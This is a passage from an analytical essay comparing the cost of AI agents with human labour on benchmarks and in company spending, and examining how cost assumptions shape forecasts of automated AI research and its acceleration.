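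Some of the rise may come from hindsight. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks, such as an analysis of the energy market in early 2025, are set at a time that has now passed, so a newer model can look up what happened. They also stress that the tasks are unusually tidy, with no irrelevant files to search through and no client to question.

OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Epoch AI more recently tested models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

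A score like 65% measures how much of a grading rubric the outputs satisfied, so it can't be used as the success rate in the cost formula. Someone still has to finish an output that meets two-thirds of the requirements, which might take a few minutes if only a chart label is missing, or most of a day if the underlying analysis is wrong.

Low-paid tasks leave little money to spend on a stronger model. A quarter of GDPval's 220 public tasks are worth less than $94 at median wages, and the cheapest is worth $12.59. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that the price of Claude Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks. They think it is a mistake to choose test domains by their share of GDP, and their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading.

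GPT-6.2 Astra leads that benchmark with 19.3%. Focusing on valuable fields makes sense for tracking the best models, but it would give a misleading picture of costs across the economy, where much of the work is cheap.

### Tests priced by the market

Other benchmarks take their human prices from actual freelance jobs. An early one was SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It contains over 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork. The jobs paid $1 million in total, with prices from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, completed jobs worth about $400,000.

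The model's reported earnings are the total that clients had paid people for the jobs the model completed. Nobody paid the model. The figure measures the value of the work at human prices and leaves out the cost of the tokens, so a model credited with $400,000 could have used $1,000 of inference or $1 million.

The Remote Labor Index extends this comparison beyond software, with 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture, product design, music and data analysis. Freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work, along with the hours it took and its price. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

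At launch in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The six were worth $1,720, out of $143,991 for the whole set. They averaged about $287 each, so Manus mostly completed the cheaper projects.

Mazeika and colleagues also reported that the average AI deliverable cost $2.34 to produce, which allows a rough cost ratio to be calculated. If that average held for Manus, which is uncertain because it covers several agents, 240 attempts would have cost about $562, or $94 for each completed project. The cost ratio would then be about a third, much higher than the 3% typical of successful runs on METR's tasks, mainly because 39 of every 40 attempts failed.

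Checking the deliverables would have used up most of the remaining cost advantage. Evaluators needed an average of 11.4 minutes per deliverable. At $22 an hour, checking all 240 once would cost about $1,000, bringing the total to about $1,560, or 91% of what the freelancers charged for the six completed projects. The evaluators could also compare each output with a finished human version, an advantage a real client would not have. Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to get slower as the work improves, because many of the early outputs had glaring errors.

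Autoflation, the paper's measure of savings, leaves out most of these costs. It prices each project at the cost of the cheapest method that succeeded, human or AI, counts failed attempts as free, and reports how far the total falls.

Autoflation would be about 1.2% with Manus alone, 0.8% after subtracting the cost of the failures, and about 0.1% after one round of checking. The public ranking, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines its cost savings similarly, counting a failed project as a saving of zero rather than a loss.

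### The latest Remote Labor Index scores

Success rates have risen sharply since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published less than eight months after the launch, gives results for three newer models. It also gives the spending limit for each project, which lets readers calculate the most a completed project could have cost.

| Model | Projects completed | Spending limit per project | Highest possible cost per completed project |
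|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

The actual costs must be lower, because the Center chose limits that most runs wouldn't reach. If Fable 5's runs averaged $40, for example, each completed project would have cost about $253, or 40% of the average freelance price. But the Center published only the limits, not the actual costs, and plans to study the effect of spending later.

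Better models account for only part of the increase in scores. Early agents had about an hour per project and a budget of $30. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent also criticized each piece of work and sent it back for revision. These changes probably raised the cost of an attempt along with the success rate, so a sixfold rise in completed projects doesn't imply a sixfold fall in the cost per completed project.

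People still need to check the work of newer models. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models' work. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. A buyer who relied on the judge would have received faulty work in at least 65% of the accepted projects.

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges still do that kind of computer work badly.

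The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on freelance projects that had taken people longer, so a time horizon fits the results poorly. Models sometimes took minutes to finish coding or digital art that takes people hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music. For varied freelance work, human hours are therefore a fair guide to the price but don't reliably predict whether an AI will succeed. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

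The choice of projects affects the totals in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those jobs, so the index omits some of the work where AI has the largest price advantage. They also left out projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, which may be harder to automate. Most of the prices are from the past five years and are not adjusted for inflation, so they slightly understate the current cost of human labor.

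### AI bills larger than payroll

Companies' spending suggests that AI work is not cheap. In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, told Axios that for Catanzaro's team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) collects this remark and several similar reports. Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. A software engineer in Stockholm guessed that their spending on Claude exceeded their salary, and some heavy users elsewhere had monthly bills above $150,000.

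A deep learning team also uses computing to train and test models. The word "compute" in Catanzaro's remark could include all of that, so the remark may not be mainly about agents doing office work. A laboratory can spend more on equipment than on scientists, but this doesn't show that the equipment is a poor substitute for them. Nvidia also sells the chips, so its teams may have easier access to computing than most.

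Even if the whole bill were for agents, each task could still be cheap. Suppose ten engineers cost $2 million a year and complete 1,000 tasks by hand, at $2,000 per task. They then start using agents and complete 20,000 tasks a year, using $120 of tokens per task. The AI bill is $2.4 million, which is more than payroll. But payroll and tokens together come to $4.4 million, or $220 per task, which is 89% less than before.

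The tokens used to port Bun cost $165,000, which is more than many engineers earn in a year but only about 18% of the estimated cost of having people do the work.

Agents can be far cheaper than people and still cost more than some tasks are worth. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 tasks are worth at least $500 each and the other 15,000 are worth only $50 each. The company would spend $1.8 million a year on tokens for the less valuable tasks and get $750,000 of value, wasting over $1 million. Using agents for these tasks wouldn't save the company the price of human labor, because it would never have paid people to do them.

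Some employers encourage this kind of waste. Engineers usually don't pay for their own tokens, and according to Landymore, Meta's performance reviews partly depend on how much AI an employee uses. Some technology workers compete to use the most tokens. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has suggested recruiting engineers by offering them tokens worth about half their base salary. An employee with a large allowance and a manager who wants to see it used has little reason to ask whether a task is worth $120.

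An exhausted budget shows even less about the cost of a task. If Uber had planned to spend its 2026 budget evenly over the year, using it up by late April would mean spending at least three times as fast as planned. That could happen if each task cost more than expected, engineers found more uses for the tools, or the finance department guessed too low before anyone knew how popular the tools would be.

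More recent evidence suggests that growth in volume is a large part of the explanation. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI research from December 2026 found that weekly requests per active business user to the company's frontier models grew 3.5-fold between April and November. If the average cost of a request stayed the same, spending per user on these models would also have grown 3.5-fold, with no change in the cost of a task.

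Requests are an imperfect measure of work, because one task can take many of them, and some of the growth may come from users switching from cheaper models. To find out whether AI is saving money, a company has to count completed tasks as well as dollars. In OpenAI's scorecard for finance chiefs, Friar suggests following one workflow over time and recording whether each result was ready to use, needed correction or had to go to a person. If the bill triples, each usable result costs 40% less if the number of usable results grows fivefold, but three times as much if that number stays the same.

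## What task costs imply for forecasts of automated AI research

AI companies use a lot of AI themselves, much of it to build their next models. Many forecasters have tried to estimate when AI could do AI research without people. Their forecasts all depend on an assumption about cost, whether or not they state it, because an AI that did a researcher's job for 50 times the salary would change much less than one that did it for a fiftieth.

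### Milestones with a price attached

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, includes cost in the definition of its milestone, a superhuman coder. A company must be able to use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers building experiments but not choosing them.

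Together, the two conditions require agents to do at least 900 times as much coding as the current staff for a twentieth of the compute budget. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who cost $300,000 a year each, and spends $10 billion a year on computing. The agents would have to do the work of 900,000 engineers for $500 million, or about $560 per engineer-year, a cost ratio of about 0.2%. At the 3% ratio typical of successful runs on METR's tasks, the same work would cost $8.1 billion, about 16 times the $500 million available.

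To know whether a system meets this definition, we would need the cost of finished tasks inside the company, including failed attempts. We would price the tokens at what they cost to produce, because a lab running its own model doesn't pay the list price. We would also need the cost of review. If checking took 1% as long as doing the work, reviewing the output of 900,000 engineers would keep 9,000 people busy.

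The group's December 2025 model (AI Futures, 2025) forecasts an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which can replace an AI project's entire coding staff but doesn't have to outnumber it 30 to 1. Replacing the 1,000 engineers in the example at a 3% ratio would cost $9 million a year in inference, less than 0.1% of the compute budget. Cost would barely matter at that ratio, unless the hardest parts of the job cost far more than METR's tasks do.

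The model dates this milestone by extending METR's time-horizon trend, then adjusting for changes in computing, hiring and the help AI gives to researchers. Eli Lifland's own median forecast at the time was mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085. The model's dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than the group's earlier dates, largely because the assumed help from AI before that point was smaller.

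Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) omits the price of AI labor. It assumes that once AI can do a research task, AI does it so quickly that only the remaining human tasks limit the pace of the work. If AI does a share f of the tasks, labor speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so 99% automation gives a 100-fold speedup.

The saving in money would be smaller. If AI does 99% of the tasks at 3% of the human price, and people do the rest, the work costs about 4% of what it did, a 25-fold saving. If people also have to check the AI's work, at 10% of the human price, the saving falls to about sevenfold.

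In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR defines three milestones for AI in a field by what would happen if the people or the AIs stopped working. AI reaches adequacy when removing all the people would no longer stop progress. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed up progress, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse.

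Suppose a lab makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, 40 with people alone and 30 with AI alone. AI has reached adequacy but not parity, since removing the people would reduce progress by 70 units and removing the AI would reduce it by only 60. If AI alone could make 45 units, it would have reached parity, although the lab would still lose more than half its progress without the people. Cotra had earlier defined full automation as losing less than 25% of progress when the people are removed, which in this example would require AI alone to make more than 75 units.

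The definitions of parity and adequacy don't specify a budget, but whether AI meets them depends on it. A lab that fired its researchers could spend their salaries on tokens and chips, and a lab that gave up AI could hire more people. A fair comparison would hold total spending constant, so it would need score curves for people alone, AI alone and the two together. METR notes that agents beating people at every budget across all of frontier AI research would count as parity. On the NanoGPT speedrun, people overtook the best agent at a budget of about $3,300.

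### From possible to affordable

Suppose an AI first solves a task at ten times the human price. If the fixed-score cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as recent benchmark records suggest, the AI will match the human price in about 12 to 17 months. In general, the delay in years is:

delay = ln(starting cost ratio) / ln(yearly price fall)

| Cost ratio when AI first solves the task | Delay if prices fall 5-fold a year | Delay if prices fall 10-fold a year |
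|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | None | None |
| 2 | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 12 months |
| 30 | 25 months | 18 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 24 months |

New abilities may get cheaper faster than this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year. At that rate, a task that starts at ten times the human price would match it in eight months. Review delays the match because it doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. If checking the work costs half as much as having a human do it, the token cost has to fall to half the human price, which takes 16 to 22 months at the usual rates.

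The table suggests that Lifland and Jurkovic underestimated how long it would take to go from a system that matches engineers at human cost and speed to one that is 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster. Lifland's median was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6, while professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave 13.5. All of them gave wide ranges, and Lifland's ran from one month to four years.

These estimates drew on Epoch AI's 2025 price trends, which showed prices falling much faster than Epoch AI now estimates. At that slower rate, a 30-fold cost reduction takes 18 to 25 months, even if the extra speed adds no cost.

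Agents may start out cheaper than people, though. From a chart in METR's first time-horizon study, Lifland and Jurkovic judged that agents were already about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, which is the better guide to a buyer's bill. They therefore shortened the delay to 4 months in a second version of their forecast.

Jurkovic guessed that the first systems able to do an engineer's job would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less than an engineer. But Jurkovic thought developers might always keep running costs low, in which case there would be no delay.

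A delay of the kind Ord predicted, if it exists, matters more when abilities are growing quickly. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in 12 months and about 27-fold in 17. A company that had to wait that long for each new ability to become affordable would be using agents with horizons 10 to 27 times shorter than the best available. A forecaster who took automation dates directly from METR's trend would then be 12 to 17 months too early.

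The run-level data from METR's tasks don't show such a delay, because successful runs near each leading model's horizon already cost far less than hiring a person. A delay could still appear on research tasks that last for months, or on tasks where the agent has to run expensive experiments to check whether it has succeeded.

Labs also have reasons to pay more than the human price. Suppose a person would take a 40-hour week to finish a program for $6,000, and an AI could finish it overnight for $60,000. If 1,000 chips at $3 an hour would otherwise sit idle until the program was ready, each lost day would cost $72,000. The extra $54,000 for the AI would pay for itself in less than a day.

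A lab couldn't afford to pay ten times the human price for AI to do all of its research labor. If labor makes up 30% of the cost of research, paying that price for a tenth of the labor would raise the total cost by 27%, and paying it for all of the labor would raise the total to 3.7 times the original. Labs will therefore probably automate urgent work that holds up expensive equipment before prices fall, and wait longest to automate routine work that nobody is waiting for.

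### Cheap labor and expensive experiments

Even very cheap AI labor might not make research cheap, because research also needs computing power to run experiments. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. Cheaper labor would reduce the cost of research more if extra labor could replace some of the experiments.

Suppose labor is 30% of the cost of research, computing for experiments is the other 70%, and AI cuts the price of labor to a tenth. If every unit of research needs fixed amounts of labor and computing, the labor cost falls from 30% of the original total to 3%, and the computing cost stays at 70%. Research then costs 73% of what it did, so the same budget buys about 1.4 times as much. Even with free labor, research would cost 70% of what it did.

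Economists often use a more flexible assumption, the Cobb–Douglas function. With these cost shares, research output is proportional to L^0.3 × K^0.7, where L is labor and K is experiment compute. Ten times as much labor with the same compute produces about twice as much research (10^0.3 ≈ 2). If the price of labor falls tenfold, the lab can buy that much labor on the same budget, so each unit of research costs about half as much. The gain has no ceiling, but each further doubling requires another tenfold fall in the price of labor.

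Both are special cases of a formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

new cost / old cost = [0.3 × w^(1 − σ) + 0.7]^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here w is the new price of labor divided by the old one. Fixed proportions correspond to σ = 0, and the formula approaches Cobb–Douglas as σ approaches 1. The table shows how many times cheaper research becomes.

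| Elasticity | Labor 10 times cheaper | Labor 100 times cheaper | Labor 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.87 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 31 | 301 |

The gains in the first row also assume that the lab can spend its savings on more chips. If it can't get more, the extra labor produces no extra research under fixed proportions.

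Estimates of the elasticity differ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) fitted equations of this kind to data from four AI companies. In their basic version, labor and computing replace each other easily. Their second version accounted for the growing size of the leading models, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive each year. In that version, the two are complements, with an elasticity below 1. With only four companies to study, the choice between the versions depends mainly on how large an experiment has to be for researchers to learn anything from it about the next model.

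In July 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models whether AI's contribution to AI research could feed back strongly enough to sustain its own acceleration. A low elasticity makes that harder, because the extra AI labor soon has too few experiments to work on.

The 0.87 in the table corresponds to the AI Futures model's median value, as reported in Kwa's METR note. The group included Cobb–Douglas in its plausible range but chose a slightly lower value because it seemed implausible that a fixed number of researchers with infinite computing would make infinite progress, as Cobb–Douglas implies. Kwa thinks this is less absurd than it sounds, since developers with unlimited computing might build superintelligence within days or weeks.

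Kwa also argues that the exact choice makes little difference to forecasts, because the ratio of labor to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. The table supports this for a 10-fold change, where 0.87 and 1 give almost the same answer, but at 100-fold their answers differ by about 30%. The choice between 0.87 and zero matters much more.

Labor's share of research costs is uncertain too. In Kwa's model, it ranges from 12% to 35%. Under Cobb–Douglas, a tenfold cut in labor costs would then make research 1.3 to 2.2 times cheaper. A cut that large would also be hard to achieve. If AI cost 3% as much as human labor, it would have to take over about 93% of the work. If checking its work cost another 10% of the human price, a tenfold cut would be impossible.

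Labor might replace experiments in several ways. A researcher with more time can find bugs before a run starts, test an idea on a smaller model or learn more from old results. AI Futures also suggests that a lab with vast amounts of AI labor could move to research that needs less computing. Its model gives a large role to research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, because better choices produce more progress from the same chips. Better coding alone matters less in the model as experiment compute runs short.

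The NanoGPT agents spent heavily on trying variations and don't yet show this kind of saving. But they were told to improve a score within a large budget, not to save computing, so their behavior may be a poor guide to what a lab could get from agents that had to save it.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up research at a leading lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

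The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

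Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR did report finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

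Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI doing the research must plausibly be the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

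METR and Cotra both put the date earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Cotra reads the November assessment as meaning that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

A third piece of evidence is Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa inferred from this that coding agents alone probably make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

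A simpler calculation than Kwa's shows how the inference depends on the value of code. If research output is a Cobb–Douglas function in which coding has an exponent of one third, and other work stays the same, eight times as much code produces twice as much research (8^(1/3) = 2). With an exponent of one sixth, it produces about 1.4 times as much.

A reader commenting on Kwa's note considers the case where coding and other work must be done in fixed proportions. If coding had taken half of people's time, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise would mean that coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time, which seems too high for researchers. So either the extra code is replacing other kinds of work, or much of it is worth less than the code people used to write.

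None of these figures measures cost per result. METR measured progress per year, Anthropic's threshold compares two such rates, and merged code is an input to research rather than a result. A lab that doubled its rate of progress while tripling its research spending would pay 50% more for each unit of progress.

Cotra's post connects the pace of progress to the amount of labor behind it. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute, so if methods alone account for a doubling in the pace of progress, they must be improving at more than twice the old rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labor and experiment compute are equally important under Cobb–Douglas, effective labor must have grown by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

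The required increase depends heavily on labor's share. If labor counts for 30% instead of half, the exponent rises from 2 to 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the required increase is 10- to 39-fold even before adjusting for harder ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report speedups of about 12-fold, which fits Cotra's figure. However, METR recommends caution about self-reports, and Anthropic's earlier self-reported speedup, for Claude Mythos Preview, was around fourfold.

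Cotra compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. If that is right, the cost of hiring people doesn't limit what a lab would pay for AI, because hiring couldn't produce the same effect.

METR's result also gives some evidence about whether labor can replace experiments. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. If research needs labor and experiments in fixed proportions, and labor is 30% of costs, even free labor could raise research output only about 1.4-fold on the same budget. METR's central estimate therefore suggests that labor can replace some experiments, or that AI makes experiments more efficient. But METR's lowest estimates are compatible with fixed proportions,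 and the calculation assumes that the budget for experiments didn't start growing faster.

### Early and late forecasts

Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from this year's progress. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though the inputs are very uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. The increase came partly from strong results on very large, easy-to-check software tasks, where review adds the least to the cost.

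Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

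Patel's and Erdil's forecasts are partly about different things, so both could be roughly right. AI could match the best researchers in ability years before it takes over all the work, especially if experiments or checking remain slow and expensive. Cost data would be most useful for judging how long that gap is likely to last.

Falling token prices wouldn't help much to decide between Patel's and Erdil's forecasts, since both are compatible with them. The full cost of a research advance, including labor, tokens, failed ideas and experiments, would be more informative. Suppose a lab's labor becomes 100 times cheaper. If the cost of each further 1% gain in training efficiency falls fourfold or more, after adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, then experiments aren't holding research back much, which favors Patel's forecast. If that cost falls only about 1.4-fold, experiments are a firm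 limit and Erdil's later date looks more likely.

Expenditure horizons on problems that labs care about would also help. If agents working alone keep their lead over people at budgets of millions of dollars, and their improvements still work on large models, that would favor the earlier date. If each new model finds improvements more cheaply but stalls at about the same point, the horizon will hardly grow and people will remain more cost-effective for most of the work.

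The cost of checking open-ended research matters too. Mathematics has been unusually favorable to AI in this respect because a computer can verify a proof cheaply. Patel's comparison with mathematics will look weaker if reviewers need as long to judge an AI's research plan in 2028 as they do now, and stronger if labs start to act on such plans with little review and the labs' cost per successful project falls.

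Labs already hold most of the records needed for these tests but have little reason to publish them. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which would probably include the price of a research advance.
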